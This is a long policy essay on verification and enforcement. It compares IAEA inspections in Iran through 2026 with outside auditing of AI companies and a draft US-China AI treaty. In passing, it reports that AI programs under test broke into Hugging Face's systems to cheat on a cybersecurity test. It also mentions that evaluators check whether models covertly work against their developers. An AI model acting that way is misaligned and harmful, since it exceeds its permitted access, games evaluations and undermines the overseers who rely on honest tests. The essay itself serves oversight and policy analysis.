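The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Israel started bombing on 13 June. The United States joined in on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending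 cooperation with the agency.

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for resuming inspections. By November, the IAEA (2025) told its Board, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks. But Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered snapback, and the six old Security Council resolutions took effect again at the end of September. The parties had designed snapback so that no veto could stop it, but it still depended on states to carry out the resolutions, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

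According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran took no steps to implement the Cairo agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution demanding information about its uranium.

In February 2026, Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran, the second on 26 February. On 27 February, the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a war that had not formally ended in December. Attacks on nuclear sites were smaller than in 2025, but satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and severe damage to a heavy water production plant.

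On 10 June, the Board voted 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, to demand that Iran declare its remaining uranium and let inspectors verify it, The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* reports. About a week later, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections didn't resume at the bombed sites. Iran says the United States broke the memorandum within weeks by attacking again.

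### The second referral

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that 23 members voted in favour and eight abstained. Russia, China and Niger voted against. China and Russia can veto resolutions in the Security Council, but they had no veto on the Board.

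Speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, Farrey (2026) argued in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that the vote was a duty, because the agency's statute requires a referral after a finding of non-compliance. She said the Board had postponed the referral for more than a year to give Iran time to comply.

Iran's ambassador disputed the Board's June 2025 finding of non-compliance. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the Board that non-compliance requires credible evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. But the Board based its finding partly on Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which lets it act when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred. Without such a rule, a state could avoid any finding by keeping inspectors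 away from the evidence. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, and should say plainly whether refusing an inspection counts as a breach and whether an attack on the site excuses the refusal.

The Security Council met on 27 October, and Grossi again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars, called it "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Even without the veto, the Council would have had little left to threaten, because Iran was already under a naval blockade and the United States was threatening more air strikes.

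### What the inspectors no longer know

The 440.9 kilograms is an estimate of Iran's stockpile on the day the bombing began. Nobody outside Iran can say how much of that uranium still exists. About 60 percent of it, or 265 kilograms, was uranium-235. The IAEA assumes that a state could make a bomb from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

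| Question | Last reliable information | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much 60 percent uranium does Iran have? | An estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Unknown |
| Where is it? | Inspectors measured it at declared sites before the attacks | The agency believes that over 200 kg remains at one site but hasn't checked |
| Is Iran enriching uranium? | Regular inspections until June 2025 | The agency can't verify whether enrichment has stopped |
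| How many centrifuges does Iran have? | Access to the workshops until February 2021 | Unknown |
| What is in the new plant at Isfahan? | Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 | The agency doesn't know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material |

Grossi has said that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium is probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In early 2026, satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly passing its entrance, but they couldn't show what was inside.

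Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June and September 2026, the only site they saw in either quarter. In its November report, the agency said it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and it suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

### Stonewalling or self-defence

At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said that inspectors were ready to return and that Grossi saw no technical reason to keep them out. The day before, Iran had told members it had "no ... solid guarantee" that information from inspections wouldn't be used for further attacks, since the United States sits on the Board and would receive it. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports both statements. Iran also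 said that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

Iran's fear is reasonable, because the United States had bombed its nuclear sites and was openly considering doing so again. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that on 4 September, five days before the referral, Trump said of a fortified mountain site near Natanz, "We may hit Pickaxe very soon". The Western answer that inspectors could technically get in doesn't address what might happen after they leave.

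But the fear can't explain everything Iran has refused. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years before the first strikes, and it had failed to explain the uranium traces since 2019. The fear also doesn't easily explain why inspectors have seen only Bushehr in 2026. The June 2025 attacks left ten other declared facilities undamaged, and inspectors had returned to many of them that autumn.

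Najafi also argues that the attacks made access impossible, and impossibility can excuse a state from an obligation under the law of treaties. He denies that Iran has suspended its obligations, although an Iranian law of July 2025 suspended cooperation. Access wasn't impossible everywhere. Inspectors went to Bushehr in June 2026, about two months after attacks damaged a structure some 350 metres from the reactor.

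Iran also seems to be using access as a bargaining chip. Grossi told the Board in September that Iran wouldn't cooperate until it reached a wider political agreement. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that by late November the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, was demanding that the agency first condemn the attacks. A condemnation might matter to Iran politically, but it wouldn't make the location of a uranium store less useful to anyone planning to bomb it. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran also refuses to negotiate about its nuclear programme until the war formally ends, and wants reparations, the release of its frozen assets and an end to the blockade.

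Iran probably has several reasons to refuse. Hiding the remaining uranium protects it from bombers, keeps open the option of building a weapon, and gives Iran something to trade. Outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone how much each reason matters to Iran.

### When inspections help an attacker

Suppose a state has kept every rule but fears an attack. Without inspectors, it puts the chance of an attack at 40 percent and the damage at 50 units, for an average loss of 20 units. If it admits inspectors, their findings will help the attacker choose targets and raise the damage to 100 units. If the chance of an attack stays at 40 percent, admitting inspectors doubles the average loss to 40 units. The state gains from inspections only if a clean report brings the chance of an attack below 20 percent.

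More generally, if inspections multiply the damage from an attack by k, they have to divide the chance of an attack by more than k. The other members could also penalise a refusal, but if inspections don't reduce the chance of an attack in this example, the penalty has to be above 20 before even an innocent state will admit inspectors.

A clean report helps more if the attacker believes it. In the example from Iraq, the government didn't much trust the inspectors, so a clean report cut its suspicion only from 90 to 78 percent. If the chance of an attack is proportional to that suspicion, an innocent state can accept only about 15 percent more damage from an attack in exchange for the report. With the better inspectors in that example, suspicion falls to 31 percent, and the state can accept almost three times the damage. But more thorough inspectors also learn more about what to bomb.

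Fear of attack also makes a refusal harder to interpret. Suppose half of all states comply, and every violator refuses inspections. If only one in ten compliant states refuses, about 91 percent of refusing states are violators. If fear makes eight in ten compliant states refuse, the figure falls to 56 percent. A suspicious government that ignores this will mistake frightened, compliant states for violators, and if it then threatens them, it gives them more reason to refuse.

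*Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in the US newspaper The Jewish Press, argues the opposite, that transparency is "the surest protection against attack". That is true if a clean report would stop the potential attacker. Inspections didn't protect Iran's declared enrichment plants in 2025, but inspectors there had been reporting a growing stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium. Iran is therefore a poor test of what happens to a state that opens its sites and has nothing alarming in them.

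A threat gets inspectors in only if the threatened state expects that admitting them will make it safer, as Iraq did after the raids of January 1993. Israel attacked Iran on the day Iran had agreed to show inspectors its new plant, and the 2026 war began two days after a round of talks. Whatever the attackers' motives, Iran had little reason to believe that cooperating would prevent another strike.

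### How much the findings contributed to the strikes

Two attacks on Iran each came one day after the agency or its Board had criticised it. Iran treats this as proof that the criticism was part of a plan to attack. But an air campaign takes far longer than a day to prepare, so neither criticism is likely to have caused the decision to attack. Either may have helped the attackers justify it, and that alone could make a state reluctant to show inspectors anything they might criticise.

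The agency's observations before the 2026 war are weak evidence that inspectors provide targets. It had watched the vehicles at Isfahan in commercial satellite images, which any government could buy, and the attackers didn't need inspectors to tell them that Natanz existed. Iran has accused Grossi of giving sensitive information to the United States and Israel, but the public record doesn't establish that he did. Still, US technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's equipment in Iraq, which makes the worry that inspections help attackers harder to dismiss.

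The agency most needs to find the surviving uranium and the new plant at Isfahan, and those discoveries would also be the most useful to an attacker now. Trump has claimed that the United States already knows about everybody moving at Pickaxe. If that is true, inspections there would add little to the danger. The $20 million reward suggests that the United States knows less about some other sites, where inspections could add more.

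For AI, the risk would depend on what the inspectors learned. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, so confirming its address would not help an attacker much. But inspectors might also learn which building held a developer's most advanced model, how to disable its cooling, or where its computer security was weak. A rival could use this information to bomb or hack the site, so a developer might refuse such an inspection even if it were obeying every limit.

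### Making it safer to admit inspectors

The agency could tell Board members whether Iran's total stock matched its declaration without telling them where the uranium was. Grossi's staff have already shown some flexibility by offering to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's nuclear organisation in Tehran before visiting the plant. Iran might also bring its uranium to a place of its choice for weighing, so that inspectors wouldn't learn where the uranium is normally stored, although satellites might follow the trucks. These arrangements would all require members to trust the staff more and accept a report whose details they can't check.

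An AI agreement could go further if chips could reliably report how much computing power a training run had used without revealing which building they were in. Members would then learn about the breach without learning where to attack. They would still need to check that no other chips existed, and that search would have to include physical places.

The parties could also protect inspected sites from attack. In 1985 and 1990, the IAEA's member states passed resolutions that describe an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a violation of the UN Charter but set no automatic penalty. Najafi says in Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* that the agency's governing bodies passed nearly ten resolutions after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Citing declassified US documents, Iran's mission claims that Washington, by threatening to cut the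 agency's budget, prevented it from fully suspending Israel.

A future agreement could set the penalty in advance. A member that attacked an inspected site might automatically lose its vote and its access to inspection reports. That probably wouldn't deter a state that feared a rival's decisive lead in AI, but it would at least stop the attacker from receiving the next report. If the agreement were between only two powers, however, a body that stopped reporting to one of them would no longer be enforcing anything between them.

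The parties could also promise a period without penalties after a finding, so that the accused state had time to comply. In June 2025, less than a day passed between the Board's finding and the first bombs. A long delay would be dangerous with AI, because a developer could use it to finish a forbidden training run. The parties could therefore require the developer to switch off the relevant chips immediately and let inspectors watch them, in exchange for safety from attack while the body investigated.

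## Outside auditors and regulators of AI companies in 2026

A third-party body that checks AI companies inside one country should have an easier job than the IAEA. Iran could turn inspectors away because no government had authority over it, whereas a government can fine an AI company, seize its records or stop it from trading. By the end of 2026, though, the outsiders with the closest view of the leading American developers were there at the companies' invitation, and none of them could impose a penalty.

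### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI in general. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories promised four layers of control over their most advanced models, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

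1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, known as its alignment. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

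The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories promised to develop AI carefully, but they didn't agree to cap computing power or pause any kind of research. Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

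Officials met the companies on 3 December and set some dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee "will aim" to have reviewed its compliance. The companies are writing those standards themselves, and an auditor hired on time could start work a month before the standards exist.

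The government has given itself only a small role in overseeing AI companies. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the force's leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson and two other officials. They have 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Their announced tasks don't include inspecting or punishing companies, and Trump described the aim as keeping America in the lead.

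If an auditor finds a serious fault, the report goes to a committee of the audited company's board. The directors may well order a fix, because they would be held responsible for an accident they had been warned about. But the other five companies have no right to see the report, and they haven't agreed on what to do if one of them breaks its commitments. In the two-developer game, by contrast, a rival could respond to a breach once it noticed.

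### Six visitors at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had already promised more than this. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged similar "employee-like access". Outside testers normally receive a model and report how it performs. Embedded evaluators can also watch training, read internal documents and question staff.

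Public alarm over a series of incidents prompted both pledges. In the best-known incident, in July, AI programs that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Some of the year's other incidents arose during tests run by an outside evaluation firm, so outsiders can create risks as well as uncover them.

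Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

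Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. A trial period is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable in its first report, because the company is still deciding how far to trust it.

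UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank inspector works for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove the inspector. METR can only publish what it finds, and no law requires Anthropic to let it stay.

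### Four narrower assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms, as do the passages of OpenAI's announcement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main restriction |
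|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | It covers one run, and the scope of a second assessment is still open |
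| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

This is still less access than an employee has, as Transluce openly says. Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI decides which models and documents they see. Apollo's six people have four months, but if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. In the NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards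 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Compliance would be the main thing to check in an AI agreement.

Transluce's restriction on internal models would also cripple an AI agreement, because a developer that secretly broke a limit would probably keep the new model to itself, at least at first. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read them. But a rival that had stopped its own research in return for OpenAI's promise would learn nothing.

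The assessors did win the right to report OpenAI's refusals, which is a small concession for OpenAI but could be very useful. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI declined to confirm something that an employee had told Apollo. Readers would think little of one refusal in fifty requests, but they might draw a conclusion from ten refusals that all concerned the same model. Members of an AI agreement could ask their inspectors for the same kind of list, which the inspectors could compile without revealing any secrets.

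### What an evaluator has to lose

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can influence evaluators without a veto. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits. They received a more complete set of the AI programs' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they then changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgment when writing the report.

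Their worry was public-spirited, since the next investigation might matter more than one paragraph in this report, but it still gives the audited company influence. In the inspection game, a body that gained 4 from catching a violation and lost 6 from missing one faced violations in 10 percent of cases. Suppose the body values its continued access at 20, and a harsh report brings a 15 percent chance of losing it. That expected loss of 3 reduces the gain from a catch to 1, and the violation rate rises to 1/(1 + 6), or about 14 percent, even if the company never threatens anybody.

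Employees have more to lose than evaluators. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, an evaluator with a few weeks on site depends on employees to say where to look, and the dismissals will make some of them hesitate. A legal right to talk to inspectors would help more than a promise by the company.

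Even a fearless evaluator may miss a lot. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI programs, whose judgment they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the results were often wrong or overconfident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that clean test results are also limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. An auditor can count chips or read a training log more confidently than it can certify a model's intentions, so an AI agreement would be easier to audit if it limited computing power.

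### Who pays the auditor

The companies' evaluators are funded in different ways. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks.

Anthropic directly pays its other main evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025.

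That conflicts with a public letter that more than 100 researchers signed on the day of the announcement. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the AI companies they assess, and no payment that depends on their findings. Because Accenture is large, it could survive losing Anthropic's fees more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its largest donor. But its joint business with Anthropic does better when customers trust Claude, so it has a reason to avoid a damaging report even if its fee is fixed.

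*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) treats this dependence as one of the main threats to honest audits. It proposes that outside experts examine a developer's confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. If a company can choose among auditors, it can look for a favourable one, and developers already have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from more auditing but would also lose from some of the rules it proposes.

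Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard contracts, which would make it less useful for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

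Auditors could be paid from a pooled fund. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. In Gujarat, a central fund helped make pollution auditors honest, but the researchers had raised the money and assigned the auditors at random. If six AI companies supplied the money and controlled the budget, a single company could no longer punish its auditor, but all six might prefer a cheap and lenient one. A government could avoid this by setting a levy on the companies and letting someone else appoint the auditors.

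Insurers could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require the companies they buy AI from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer that expected to pay for an accident would want an accurate audit before it set the premium. It would care less about a catastrophe too large for it to cover, because it can't lose more than it owns.

The paper's most important proposal for an AI agreement is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the Bova model, regulators stayed vigilant only if the paymaster found the violations they had missed, and the nonprofit could find such violations. Without it, a lenient auditor may face no penalty until after an accident.

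Brundage and colleagues also sort audits into four levels by how much they can prove. The lowest level matches the best current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. A customer may be content with the lower levels, but a rival giving up a chance to lead needs to know that it isn't being deceived. Current audits can't give it that assurance, whoever pays for them.

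### Laws with penalties behind them

American states have begun to make some outside auditing compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 will require the developers it covers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are part of a group of new laws that, according to Crowell & Moring, set up a process for validating AI auditors. The federal FRONTIER Act would introduce independent evaluation nationwide, but Congress hasn't passed it.

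A yearly audit is better suited to checking whether a company has sound procedures than to catching a sudden breach. If a developer starts a forbidden three-month training run the day after its auditor leaves, the run will end nine months before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they recommend combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases.

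States can also punish companies under laws that don't mention audits. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The FTC is also investigating the industry. The Accord's signatories therefore face legal risk even though the Accord itself has no legal force, and an auditor's report could become evidence in a case like California's. That makes a bad finding more damaging to the company and gives it another reason to prefer auditors who are unlikely to report one.

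The European Commission has the most complete set of powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, up to 3 percent of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

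Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider that refuses it access to a model. A company therefore can't escape a penalty by hiding the evidence, a loophole that Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement was meant to close.

These fines could deter ordinary corner-cutting. If the company with a turnover of €40 billion has an even chance of being caught, its expected fine is up to €600 million, more than the €200 million it would save on safety work. But a decisive lead worth many times the company's yearly income would outweigh that fine. An order to withdraw the model would hurt more, but only if the company still needed European customers.

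The AI Act also applies mainly to models that a provider puts on the European market, so a developer that trained a stronger model abroad and used it only for its own research might never come under the Commission's powers. The Act doesn't cover AI made solely for military purposes either, and its inspectors could do little about a secret state project.

| | White House Accord | Embedded evaluators | Illinois and California | European Commission |
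|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the rules | The companies | Each company, in talks with its evaluators | State legislatures | EU governments and parliament |
| Inspecting | An internal team and an outside auditor | The evaluator, as far as the company allows | Independent auditors | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| Finding a breach | The auditor, who reports to the board | The evaluator, who publishes with redactions | Auditors, then officials and courts | The Commission |
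| Choosing the penalty | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | State officials and courts | The Commission, up to the legal limit |
| Carrying it out | The company, by fixing the problem | The company, by fixing the problem | The state | The Commission |
| Who chooses the inspector | The company | The company | Probably the developer, under state rules | The Commission |
| Who pays the inspector | The company | The company, or the evaluator's donors | Probably the developer | The public |

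### The case for self-policing

Companies that police themselves can move faster than a legislature. People who spoke to Reuters said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, though Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions. By 15 October, Anthropic had METR staff in its offices with the right to publish without the company's approval. Illinois, by contrast, will not have its first yearly audits until 2028. Nobody yet knows how much access an evaluator needs or which redactions are reasonable, so a law passed in 2026 might have locked in the wrong rules.

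The companies also understand their systems better than officials do, and they have trade secrets that an evaluator could carry to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but an AI agreement needs someone who can compare developers by the same standard. METR's work with both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that this problem can be managed, perhaps with separate teams.

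Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that whoever makes a product is responsible for it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes him as saying that a company shouldn't release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. A company that ignores this advice can lose customers, face lawsuits and damage its share price, and both OpenAI and Anthropic may soon go public. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents that embarrassed them, so their promises of openness have some substance.

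Huang's rule works for a product that fails after customers start using it. It doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. It also relies on the company bearing most of the harm it causes. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company 10 but creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs everyone 5,000 in total, of which the company pays 500. The company skips the test because it expects to gain 10 and lose 5, even though the expected loss to everyone is 50. A company that pays for the test also falls behind one that skips it.

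OpenAI's embedded assessors are the best evidence so far of how a voluntary promise works in practice. The company admitted them voluntarily, as thezvi acknowledges, and they may find problems that it would have missed. But its chief executive promised employee-like access in September, and the access it provided in November was much narrower. The company was criticized but faced no other penalty. A law could require a minimum of access while leaving evaluators and companies free to experiment with methods, which would keep most of the speed that makes self-policing attractive.

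### A government above both companies

A government that has authority over both developers can make threats between them unnecessary, because its courts can collect the fine that replaced those threats in the two-developer game.

A public rule would also solve a legal problem for companies that try to restrain each other. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, and warn that the signatories' regular meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. An agreement to punish any company that moved too fast would look even more like a cartel. If a legislature sets the limit and a regulator enforces it, companies that comply are obeying the law.

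In 2026, no government had imposed a limit of this kind. The American arrangements are mostly about care and openness, and the European fines apply to duties such as assessing and reducing serious risks. Companies therefore still had to guess whether a rival would hold back. Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's evaluators was a small example of mutual restraint. When OpenAI delivered less than it had promised, Anthropic's only direct response would have been to withdraw the access it gave METR, which would have made both companies harder to check.

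A government that has the power to punish AI companies may still be unwilling to use it. It may depend on the companies for tax revenue, weapons or growth, and they can lobby the officials who write the rules. A regulator can be captured even without bribery, because it may sincerely believe that what is good for the companies it regulates is good for the country.

A rival abroad makes that belief much stronger. Suppose one government can hold companies A and B to a limit, but a third developer, C, answers to another government. If the two governments face the payoffs of the two-developer game, and nobody above them can fine them, the first government does better by quietly letting A and B break the limit, whatever C does. The regulator that made threats between A and B unnecessary can then no longer count on its government to back it. Trump has put the same people, the Super Intelligence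 Force, in charge of both studying AI's risks and keeping America ahead.

A large market gives a government some power over foreign companies. The European Commission can fine American developers because they sell in Europe, much as the wardens of the Champagne fairs could put pressure on merchants who wanted to return. But a company can leave if the penalty exceeds what the market is worth to it. If a developer expects €2 billion a year in profit from Europe for the next five years, it won't accept a penalty above €10 billion to stay there, and a developer that sells nothing in Europe loses nothing by ignoring the Commission. Against a rival like that, the government at home still has to threaten or bargain with the government that controls the rival.

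## A treaty body for the United States and China

A body enforcing an AI agreement between the United States and China would have only the powers both countries agreed to give it. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a full treaty text for such a body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop progress towards AI that far outperforms humans until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

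The United States and China would lead a coalition and press every other country to join. According to the draft, if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two paused together but didn't restrain other countries, one of those countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What the inspectors would watch

The draft limits the number of calculations a developer can use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in use in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and chips, because these would let a developer build a stronger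 model without exceeding the limit.

Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities it declares to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each country would list where its chips are and update the list every 90 days.

Inspectors would stay at these facilities, at least at first, because today's chips can't reliably report how they're used. They could also install cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared calculations to check the results. Slow cables between chips would hinder training, which requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

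Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. American and Chinese officials would check compliance with the research limits by interviewing scientists, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies at around 5,000, few enough to make this conceivable.

### One veto stops training, another stops punishment

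A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections, keep the registers and propose changes to the technical rules. Its director-general could change the training limits at once in an emergency, but only for 30 days. An Executive Council would sit above the Technical Body, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto a decision by the Technical Body.

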